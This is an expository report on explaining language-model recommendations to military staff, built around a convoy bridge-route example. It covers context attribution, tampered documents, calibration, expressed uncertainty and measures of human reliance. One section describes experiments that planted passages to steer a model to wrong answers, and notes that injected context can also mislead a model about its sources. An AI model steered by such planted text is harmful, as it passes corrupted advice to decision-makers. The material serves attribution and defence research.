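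Testing five passages takes six measurements, one with all the passages and five that each leave one out. For a short answer from a model that doesn't reason first, each measurement can be a single run in which the software reads off the probability. If the model does reason first, the software has to let it reason afresh each time and count the answers over many runs. If the old trace is kept, removing the report may appear to change nothing, because the trace still contains "the bridge can take 40 tonnes". Fifty runs per measurement would clearly show the drop from 0.90 to 0.35, but a drop from 0.90 to 0.88 would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

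On the Brazilian analysts' workstation, where the preferred model took about 43 seconds per short answer, six runs would take over four minutes and 300 runs about three and a half hours. An officer in a hurry could instead remove only the item they doubt, such as the commander's preference, and run the model a few more times.

### How a duplicate hides the dependence

Leave-one-out fails when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the context also includes a staff summary that repeats the 40-tonne rating.

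| Passages with the bridge rating | Probability of "north" |
|---|---|
| Report and summary | 0.90 |
| Report only | 0.89 |
| Summary only | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.35 |

Removing either passage lowers the probability by only 0.01, so both score below the weather forecast. The recommendation depends on the bridge rating as much as before, but an officer who read only the scores would conclude that the rating didn't matter. Duplicates are common in staff work because headquarters forward and summarise each other's reports.

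A method based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles this better. It considers every order in which the passages could enter the context and averages how much each one changes the probability when it arrives. For n passages, the value of passage i is

φᵢ = Σ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! × [v(R with i) − v(R)]

where R runs over every set of passages without i, and v(R) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only R. If the other passages stay in place and only the report and the summary come and go, whichever arrives first raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.89, and the second raises it from 0.89 to 0.90. Each therefore gets the average of 0.54 and 0.01, which is 0.275, and the two scores add up to the 0.55 that the report had alone.

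The exact calculation needs a run for every possible set of passages. Five passages need 32 runs and 20 need more than a million, so in practice researchers sample a handful of orderings of the passages.

### Searching for the smallest change that flips the answer

In a briefing, a commander can use a sentence such as "without the bridge rating, the model recommends the southern road" more easily than a score. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for such explanations. It removes single passages from the context first, then pairs, then larger sets, until the answer changes or it reaches a limit on the number of tests. Among sets of equal size, it starts with those that seem most relevant to the question. It can also start with an empty context and find the smallest set of passages that produces the answer.

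With the staff summary included, the convoy's context has six passages. Removing any one of them leaves the recommendation at "north". There are 15 pairs, so the tool needs at most 21 tests, six of single passages and 15 of pairs, to find that removing the report and the summary together changes the answer to "south". This method needs only the answers, not their probabilities, so it can be used even when the supplier of a closed model doesn't provide them. But if the tool reaches its limit without finding a change, the officer knows only that it didn't find what the answer depends on, not that the answer is robust.

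The tool also changes the order of the passages. In one example, a model received several rankings of tennis players and named Roger Federer the best. When Rorseth and colleagues moved the first document to second place, the model switched to Novak Djokovic. In another, it gave an outdated US Open champion whenever the most recent document was near the middle. These are demonstrations on Llama 2, a small, old model, and the paper doesn't measure how often the tool finds the right passages, but they are reason enough for a context record to include the order of the items. If a recommendation changes when the same reports arrive in a different order, the officer should treat the choice between the roads as open.

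### Methods for long contexts

Testing every pair is impractical when a context contains hundreds of passages. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, takes a statistical approach. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, explain how it works. The software removes random sets of passages, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

P(y) ≈ b + w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ

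Here eᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is the passage's score. The default is 64 runs, however many passages there are. A sum of separate weights cannot represent the fact that either of two duplicates is enough on its own, but it does divide the credit between them. In the example with the report and the summary, an ordinary linear fit would give each a weight of 0.275, the same as the Shapley method.

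To find the most influential passages, TracLLM divides the passages into groups, scores each group as if it were a single passage, keeps the few highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until only single passages are left. Finding the top five of 200 passages this way, with five orders sampled at each stage, takes roughly 300 runs, compared with 1,000 for scoring every passage separately with the same number of orders. The method doesn't reduce the number of runs when there are only 20 passages.

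Wang and colleagues planted passages that led a small model to answer questions wrongly, then compared the methods on those questions. Each context contained 50 passages, up to five of them planted, and each method had to name the five most influential. The run counts in this table are calculated for a context of 200 passages. The accuracy and time are from Natural Questions, one of the paper's question sets.

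| Method | Runs for 200 passages | Share of named passages that were planted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 201 | 24% | 33 |
| Each passage alone | 200 | 87% | 2 |
| Shapley, sampled | 1,000 with five orders | 82% | 152 |
| ContextCite | 64 by default | 83% | 180, using 500 runs |
| TracLLM | About 300 | 89% | 144 |
| Asking the model to cite | 1 | 74% | 1 |

Leave-one-out did badly because several planted passages could each produce the wrong answer, so removing one changed little, as with the duplicated bridge rating. Giving the model each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and about 80 times faster. This works when a single passage is enough to produce the answer, but it would do worse on the convoy, where the model needs the bridge's limit from one document and the trucks' weight from another. ContextCite's time overstates how long it usually takes,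 since the researchers gave it about eight times its default number of runs to match TracLLM's computation.

Asking the model to name its sources worked fairly well here, but on long documents with planted text its accuracy fell to between 21 and 25 percent, compared with at least 94 percent for TracLLM. In all of these tests, the text responsible for the output was known. In ordinary staff work, several documents contribute a little each and nobody knows for certain which ones mattered, so the percentages probably overstate how well every method would perform there.

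### Documents that were never there

No removal test can reveal that the patrol report is missing, because every method described so far measures only how the answer depends on the passages in the context. The engineers' report would get a high score whether or not a newer report contradicted it.

Adding passages can help if the search found the missing document but left it out. When the search has ranked 20 passages and used five, software can insert each of the other 15 in turn, which takes 15 more runs, and check whether the recommendation changes. If the patrol report is among them, the probability of "north" should drop sharply when it is inserted, and the officer gets a warning about that specific document. The system cannot find a report that was never added to the store.

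A record can reveal such a gap only if it also lists what should have been there. Staffs already keep lists of the reports they expect. If patrols on the northern road report every 12 hours and the record contains no patrol report from the last day, ordinary software can flag the gap without knowing what the report would have said. This works only if somebody has written down the schedule, and it won't catch the absence of a report nobody expected, such as a call from a farmer who has seen cracks in the bridge.

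### Tampered documents

An altered or invented document can shape both an answer and its explanation. If someone has changed the bridge's limit in the engineers' report, the model may recommend the wrong road, reason correctly from the false number and cite the report accurately. A removal test will correctly show that the recommendation depended on the report, and an officer who compares the explanation with the report will find that they agree.

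Attribution becomes useful once somebody knows the answer was wrong, because it narrows the search to a few passages. Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM largely for this purpose. The model's own citations are a weaker guide, because text in the context can mislead the model about its sources as well as the answer.

Signatures and version checks work before the model reads anything. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text. Anyone can verify that the text came from that key and that nobody has changed it since. A version check confirms that a document is the latest approved edition and matches its recorded history. In the table, both apply to the engineers' report.

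| What went wrong | Does a signature catch it? | Does a version check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the engineers' key changed the limit | Yes | Yes, if a trusted copy of the hash exists elsewhere |
| The engineers issued a correction, but the model received the old edition | No, the old signature is still valid | Yes, if the correction has reached the store |
| Someone stole the engineers' key and signed a false report | No | No, if it went through normal approval |
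| The engineers measured the bridge incorrectly | No | No |
| A patrol reported a lower limit in a separate document | No | No |

The condition in the first row matters because a person with write access to a ContextNest vault can change both the documents and the hashes, as Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping copies of the latest hashes on a system that person cannot edit would expose the change. The researchers also state that their checks don't cover cases where a reviewer approves false information.

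To catch a false measurement, the staff needs another observation of the bridge from people who didn't rely on the engineers' report. A staff summary that repeats the 40-tonne figure doesn't independently confirm it, even if the summary has its own valid signature.

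## Confidence, assumptions and arguments against

An officer who has verified every document still doesn't know how likely the recommendation is to be right. Many people would want a number such as "90% confident", which is shorter than a citation, but its usefulness depends on where the software got it.

### Three ways to get a percentage

One source of a confidence estimate is the model's token probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure. For a multiple-choice question, the software reads the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D and scales them to add up to one. For a short answer, it puts the question and the proposed answer back into the context, asks whether the answer is true or false, and scales the probabilities of those two words. This takes little computation, but the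 supplier has to provide the probabilities. They are also much less informative after a reasoning trace. If the trace ends with "so the northern road is best", the model will give "north" a probability close to one, even if the reasoning was shaky.

The officer can also ask any model for a percentage, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which such estimates were less accurate than token probabilities. A model can produce any degree of doubt on request. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model a question with its correct answer and instructs the model to write 50 sentences conveying that answer, ranging from high confidence to complete uncertainty.

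Alternatively, the software can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 18 of 20 runs recommend the northern road, the agreement is 90 percent. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it takes 20 times as much computation. Because 20 runs are a small sample, the model's long-run rate could be from about 70 to 97 percent. With open-ended plans, a person or another program must also decide which plans count as the same.

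Like removal tests, these methods cannot account for the missing patrol report. Twenty runs on the same outdated engineers' report provide no more evidence about the bridge than one run does.

### Calibration, worked through

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a staff later found out which of ten recommendations had been right. These results are invented:

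| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share right, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.9 − 0.8| + (5/10) × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

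Brier = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both, but a low ECE can be misleading. A model that stated 60 percent for all ten recommendations would have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten were right, but its confidence wouldn't help the officer choose which ones to check. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.24. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. With ties counted as half, the model in the table scores 0.71 and the one that always states 60 percent scores 0.5.

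Poor calibration does harm when it moves a recommendation across the officer's threshold. If the consequences of a wrong decision meant that the officer should accept a route only when it was more than 85 percent likely to be right, they would accept every recommendation marked 90 percent, although only 80 percent of those were right. Ten results are far too few to establish that share. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the staff would need to check about 140 recommendations at the 90 percent level alone.

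### From exam questions to bridges

Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 for the first two models and 0.78 for the third. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were overconfident, while the GPT-4o version was somewhat underconfident.

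These models are old, and current ones may be better or worse calibrated. The difference in direction is more useful than the scores because a correction worked out for one model and one kind of question could make another's confidence less accurate. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 evaluation by Xiong and colleagues, in which models asked for their confidence were often overconfident, particularly on tasks requiring specialist knowledge. A good calibration score on exams is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be accurate when it answers questions about a convoy.

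A staff could measure the model's calibration on questions it has already asked, but the record would be incomplete. For example, when a commander rejects a route, nobody finds out whether trucks would have got through.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can mislead in a particular case. If one bridge report in ten is out of date, "90% confident" may be right over a hundred convoys, but an officer still can't tell whether the current convoy is one of the ten that will fail.

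### How readers judge confidence

Most users never see a confidence percentage and have to judge from the text. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing and well below the models' own. On the exam questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

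A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident in the answers than short ones of 24 to 34 words. Short explanations made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. A staff that asks for longer explanations should expect to be more confident in the answers, whether or not the answers are right.

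Matching the wording to the model's token probabilities made people's estimates better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this matching by keeping only the ratings where "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" happened to fit the probability. People's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. An officer who can telephone someone is better placed to find one, provided they know what to ask.

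Small changes in wording may matter too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. The gap between doubt and certainty is far too large to be chance. Fixed ranges for probability words, like those in Directive 203, would at least give the writer and the reader the same definitions.

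*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt on 404 people answering yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions, and could also look things up. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
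|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt improved accuracy significantly, while the smaller gain from impersonal doubt could be due to chance. But Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so it contained no information about which answers were wrong. It probably helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution improved accuracy.

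In the first-person group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 percent on questions the AI got wrong but lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2 percent on questions the AI got right. If those effects stayed the same for a better system, doubt expressed at random would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74 percent of the time. That threshold is very rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but a standard disclaimer on every answer from a mostly reliable system is probably a bad idea. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the AI again.

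### Stating what the advice depends on

The convoy officer might read, "This holds only if the bridge still bears 30 tonnes; the evidence is 38 hours old." This is more useful than "90% confident", mainly because the officer can see which fact to check and what result would reverse the advice. The officer can also combine it with other knowledge, such as a report of shelling near the river last night. With only the percentage, they can't tell whether the figure already allows for the shelling.

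The earlier costs, with a collapse 19 times as bad as a needless detour, show how much this can be worth. If "90% confident" means a 90 percent chance that the bridge will hold, and a needless detour counts as 1, the expected costs are:

- Northern road: 0.1 × 19 = 1.9
- Southern road: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Call someone who knows the bridge's condition, then choose: close to 0, plus the cost of the call

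Going by the percentage alone, the southern road is the better choice. A call that settled the question would be better than either road, as long as it took less than nine tenths of the time lost to a needless detour. The sentence about the bridge prompts the officer to make that call and is useful even if the model is badly calibrated.

It also directs attention to evidence, which people seem willing to use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, includes an experiment in which non-experts checked claims with an AI's help and could open the underlying evidence. They relied on the evidence throughout, but used it less often when they also had a written explanation. They also tried to judge the sources' reliability, although the researchers had withheld the sources' names. This was civilian fact-checking, but it supports putting the source and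 its age in the recommendation itself.

A model can generate such a sentence if the prompt asks for the assumptions behind a recommendation and the change in each that would reverse it. Software can then test the stated condition by changing the bridge's limit in the context and running the model again. If the recommendation is "north" at 40 tonnes and "south" at 20, repeatedly halving the range finds the turning point to the nearest tonne in about five more tests, though each test may need several runs if the answers vary. The turning point should be 30 tonnes. If the model still recommends the northern road at 25, the stated condition does not determine its answer, and following the recommendation would send the trucks over a bridge that cannot carry them.

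Without this kind of testing, a list of assumptions can easily become filler. "The weather remains stable" is an assumption behind almost any plan, and the one about the bridge is hard to find among 15 such items. A model may also omit an important assumption, such as that the enemy cannot reach the road, and a reader couldn't tell from the list that it was missing.

Ordinary outputs seem weak on this point. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model outputs for scenarios that included decisions about engaging or avoiding ships. The outputs averaged only 2.43 out of 5 for making their assumptions, sources or reasoning explicit, but at least 3.4 for proposing clear actions. The scores are rough because the raters often disagreed, particularly about explicitness. The pattern is still worrying, because a commander can easily follow a clear instruction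 but will find it hard to check if its assumptions are unstated.

### Evidence for and against each option

Even a recommendation with its conditions attached focuses attention on one plan. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes what he calls evaluative AI, which need not recommend anything. The software helps narrow down the options, the person chooses which to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each. Contrastive explanation, as Miller describes it, gives only the evidence for the recommended option and against the others, so it tends to persuade. For the convoy, an evaluative display might look like this:

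| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Northern road now | 30 km shorter; engineers rated the bridge at 40 tonnes | The rating is 38 hours old |
| Southern road now | Avoids that bridge | May arrive after the 1200 deadline |
| Wait for a bridge check | Settles the main doubt | Delays the supplies |

Miller argues that this fits how good decision-makers work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best trainees formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. An experienced transport officer may favour a road on first seeing the map, and could use the display to test that choice.

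Miller's paper argues for a design but does not test it. He acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than reading one answer. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when there is time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, sets the same condition about time and notes that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. A commander has that time when planning tomorrow's convoy but not when the trucks are under fire.

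One way to generate the evidence is with a statistical model. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a light patrol vehicle crossed the bridge and its crew saw no damage. This is three times as likely if the bridge is sound as if it isn't, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1. Suppose there was also shelling near the bridge, which is only a fifth as likely if the bridge is sound, so its weight is about −1.6. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up, and the odds that the bridge is sound are multiplied by 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. This lowers a starting probability of 90 percent to 84 percent.

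In experiments by Le and colleagues, people made better decisions and relied less on the system with this approach than with a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to reject correct advice than with a recommendation. But a language model that writes a list of pros and cons has usually not calculated such weights, so a trivial point and a decisive one may each get one line.

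There is some evidence that written pros and cons help anyway. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the provision of German law that each post broke. One group saw a language model's suggested provision with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. When the AI's output contained an error, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. Their wrong choices also tended to be legally closer to the right one. People who saw the single suggestion decided faster when it was correct.

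This supports Miller's proposal reasonably well, but each participant judged only two illegal posts and chose from a ready-made list of provisions. A headquarters has no complete list of courses of action. If nobody thinks of sending lighter trucks, balanced arguments about the two roads won't include that option.

Researchers are also trying to make the arguments themselves open to challenge. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using computational argumentation, in which software records how arguments support or attack one another and calculates which ones to accept. For example, the software would reject the claim "the bridge can take 40 tonnes" if a patrol reported a 25-tonne limit. If the officer added that the patrol had measured a different bridge, the software would reject the patrol's argument and accept the original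 claim again. The officer can see exactly what their objection changed, which an ordinary paragraph doesn't allow. The paper presents this as a long-term research agenda, so staff can't rely on it yet.

### Asking for objections

Unlike Miller's design, a dual explanation keeps the recommendation, and it takes only one extra prompt to generate. Palod and colleagues gave a second model a problem and the first model's answer, then asked it for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. In their experiment, people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only arguments in favour.

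The prompt calls for objections even when there is nothing to object to. In one example, the first model had solved an integral correctly. The supporting argument worked through the calculation. The opposing argument listed only possible errors that the first model hadn't made: misapplying a symmetry rule, making a sign error that would lead to a different option, and forgetting a factor of one half, which would give a result that wasn't among the options.

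A reader who knows calculus can dismiss these objections, but one who doesn't may take them seriously and reject a correct answer. A reader may also accept a wrong answer, which is more dangerous. If the second model misses a real mistake, it may raise equally vague objections instead, and the reader may conclude that the answer has survived serious criticism. The number of objections is therefore poor evidence of whether an answer is correct.

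A better prompt would require each objection to include the specific step or document in question and what would change if the objection were right. It would also allow the reply "no specific objection found", though that wouldn't prove the plan was sound. For the convoy, "the weather could get worse" would be too vague. An acceptable objection would be "the bridge rating is 38 hours old, and a limit below 30 tonnes would rule out this road", which the model could raise even though it never received the patrol report.

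## How explanations are evaluated

A list of objections, a citation or a percentage can look useful without improving anyone's decisions. Researchers test explanations by measuring the text itself, how well readers understand the system afterwards, how they feel about it, or what they decide. The text is the easiest of these to measure, but decisions are closest to what a commander cares about.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) suppose that good explanations satisfy users and help them understand the system, and that this understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If so, a staff could check an explanation's text and skip the expensive experiments. But Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither users' ratings nor tests of their understanding are good predictors of how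 well people and AI perform together.

### Scoring the text

Researchers can test faithfulness, citations and calibration without a reader. For qualities that are harder to compute, such as clarity, they use a rubric, which lists the qualities and gives a scale for each. Hoffman and colleagues offer such a checklist and want people other than the system's creators to fill it in.

Nias and colleagues at Howard University, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, wrote the rubric behind the low scores for explicit assumptions and sources in their study. Their prompts included questions such as whether an approaching object was a ship under standard procedures. Three to five people rated each of the 240 outputs from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The raters judged how a decision-maker would probably interpret the output, not whether it was correct. The paper doesn't describe them as military personnel.

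The low average of 2.43 was for what the rubric calls grounding transparency. Support for comprehension, actionability, and whether the output merited a follow-up question averaged between 3.4 and 4.2, and plausibility apparently did too. One of the paper's tables swaps the descriptions of plausibility and expressed uncertainty, but the rating questions and results use the labels consistently. Twenty-seven outputs received a 5 for comprehension from all their raters, but none did for grounding. About 35 outputs (14.6 percent) looked good but were poorly grounded.

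The raters agreed very little, however. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance. Nias and colleagues report values from 0.04 for expressed uncertainty to 0.23 for actionability, with 0.13 for grounding. Raters therefore disagreed about grounding 87 percent as much as they would have by chance. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

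Averaging over several raters helps, but slowly. If one rating has a reliability of α, the average of k ratings has a reliability of roughly

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.13, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.37, and reaching 0.8 would take about 27 raters. The averages over all 240 outputs are much steadier because individual disagreements partly cancel out, although a stricter group of raters might have given lower scores throughout. The paper's total of 960 ratings doesn't match its average of 3.25 raters per output, so it's unclear how many ratings the averages include. The study is reasonable evidence that these outputs were better at proposing actions than at showing the basis for them. The scores for any particular output are unreliable, so the figure of 35, which depends on them, is rough.

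Nias and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the outputs. Some of it may also arise because any two raters had few outputs in common. Pairs who shared at least five outputs agreed much more about actionability (0.76 on a related measure), but still agreed little about grounding (0.12). The question about grounding may be too broad. One rater could reward a clearly stated assumption while another penalised the same output for a missing source. Raters would probably agree more often on a narrow question such as "does the answer give the date of the bridge report?", but a rubric made of such questions can miss anything its writers didn't think to ask about.

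Low agreement between people also makes it hard to validate automated judges, which are language models that apply a rubric, because the usual method is to compare their scores with people's. If people barely agree, a judge that matches one of them may only reflect that person's taste, even if its scores are consistent from run to run. Automated judges are easier to validate on narrow questions, such as whether a web page supports a claim. Neither human nor automated judges can show whether an officer with two minutes would read the explanation or act on it sensibly.

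### Predicting what the system will do

A reader who understands a system should be able to predict its behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests of this. In forward simulation, people read an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, output and explanation, then predict what the system would do if the input changed. For the convoy, an officer might read why the model chose the northern road, then predict which road it would have chosen if the engineers had rated the bridge at 25 tonnes. The counterfactual test is usually more informative for explanations in words, because an explanation such as "the northern road is shorter" gives away the answer in a forward test.

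The useful figure is how much an explanation improves predictions of the model's behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures this by having people and language models make predictions first without the explanation and then with it. If officers predicted 12 of 20 choices correctly before reading the explanations and 16 of 20 afterwards, the improvement would be 20 percentage points.

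Recent studies that use language models as predictors conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped another model predict their behaviour, for every model tested. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weaker predictors but hurt stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong.

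The difference may come from the tasks. The favourable study illustrates its method with a heart disease dataset, where each case is a short list of measurements, while the other examined mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. Staff planning is closer to the open-ended prompts. An explanation that helps a new lieutenant might mislead an experienced transport officer, so a staff should test explanations with both.

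Someone can predict what a system will recommend without knowing whether the recommendation is right. For example, an officer who has learned that the model always picks the shortest road can predict every recommendation and still send trucks onto a weak bridge. Knowing how the model chooses is useful if the officer also knows something about bridges. Mueller and colleagues recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews, which could reveal whether someone predicted correctly for the right reason.

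### Asking users what they think

Satisfaction and trust scales are the easiest way to involve users. On the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues, people rate how much they agree that an explanation, for example, has sufficient detail or is useful to their goals. In a small test, eight students and junior researchers gave good explanations an average score of 42.75 and deliberately bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. An explanation that is detailed, relevant and wrong is more dangerous to a commander, and this test can't show whether the scale would detect one.

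People can also be wrong about how much they understand. Shymanski et al. describe a study by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. A staff that uses both ratings and a test should therefore probably collect ratings before and after the test.

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides the advice is the best option. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI did follow it more often, but their answers accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. A lower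 trust score may therefore be a good sign if it means people are checking the evidence.

Ratings of helpfulness can be misleading in the same way. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues rated one-sided arguments for an answer as helpful more often than dual explanations, although they judged answers slightly more accurately with the dual ones. Rating scales are still useful for finding out whether people will open an explanation, but they can't replace a record of what people did with it.

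### Right and wrong recommendations

Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. An average over all recommendations can hide a change in either. In the following hypothetical case, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and two equally skilled groups decide whether to accept them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
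|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 78 |
| Underreliance | 25% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 90% |

A report that gave only accuracy would call the explanations a success. But suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation costs five times as much as refusing a right one:

- Without explanations: 10 × 5 + 20 × 1 = 70
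- With explanations: 18 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 94

The explanations increase total harm by a third. They would save money or lives only if a wrong acceptance did less than twice as much harm as a wrong refusal. Total harm would be 80 if the staff ignored the system and refused everything, so the group with explanations did worse than that.

If wrongly accepting a recommendation does five times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, accepting makes sense only when the recommendation is more than 83 percent likely to be right. Of the recommendations people accepted, 86 percent were right without explanations and 81 percent with them, so on average their acceptances met this threshold only without explanations.

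People with explanations were also worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they accepted right recommendations 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with explanations only 5 points more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates this kind of loss from loss caused by accepting advice too often or too rarely overall. The distinction affects the remedy, because a warning to be more careful might reduce acceptances but wouldn't help anyone identify the wrong recommendations.

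*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that research often treats reliance and decision quality as the same thing. Real experiments can hide a problem much as the invented case does, though less dramatically. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved overall reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

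Palod and colleagues use a measure they call false trust:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

In the invented case, false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 14 percent (10 of 70) to 19 percent (18 of 94). A commander would want this figure for recommendations that have already passed through the staff. But someone can get a very low score by accepting almost nothing, as Palod and colleagues point out. False trust also depends on how often the system is wrong. If people accepted 95 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones, it would be 49 percent for a system that was wrong half the time and about 2 percent for one that was wrong once in 50. Comparing false trust between studies therefore makes little sense unless the systems were equally accurate.

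Time and workload need the same care. An explanation may speed up a decision because it answers the officer's question, or because it persuades them not to call the patrol. Dantas and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental demand and effort. The Brazilian analysts rated the mental demand of writing a target report without AI at 6 out of 7. If a later group with the assistant rated it at 3, the work would have felt easier, but evaluators would still have to count the errors in the reports.

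### Recording a decision before the advice

Acceptance rates don't reveal whether advice changed anyone's mind. An officer who had already chosen the northern road and then read the model's recommendation for it may not have relied on the model at all. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They ignore cases in which the advice matches the initial decision, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

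- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was initially wrong and the advice was right, the share in which they switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was initially right and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept the right answer.

Suppose each recommendation in the invented case was a choice between two roads, and both groups chose a road before seeing any advice. Each group chose correctly in 50 of the 80 cases where the system was right and in 12 of the 20 where it was wrong.

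| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 10 of 30 (33%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Eight of the wrong acceptances in each group were mistakes the officers had already made and the system confirmed. The system led officers to abandon a correct decision twice in the group without explanations and ten times in the group with them.

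Both ratios should be as high as possible, but raising one can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

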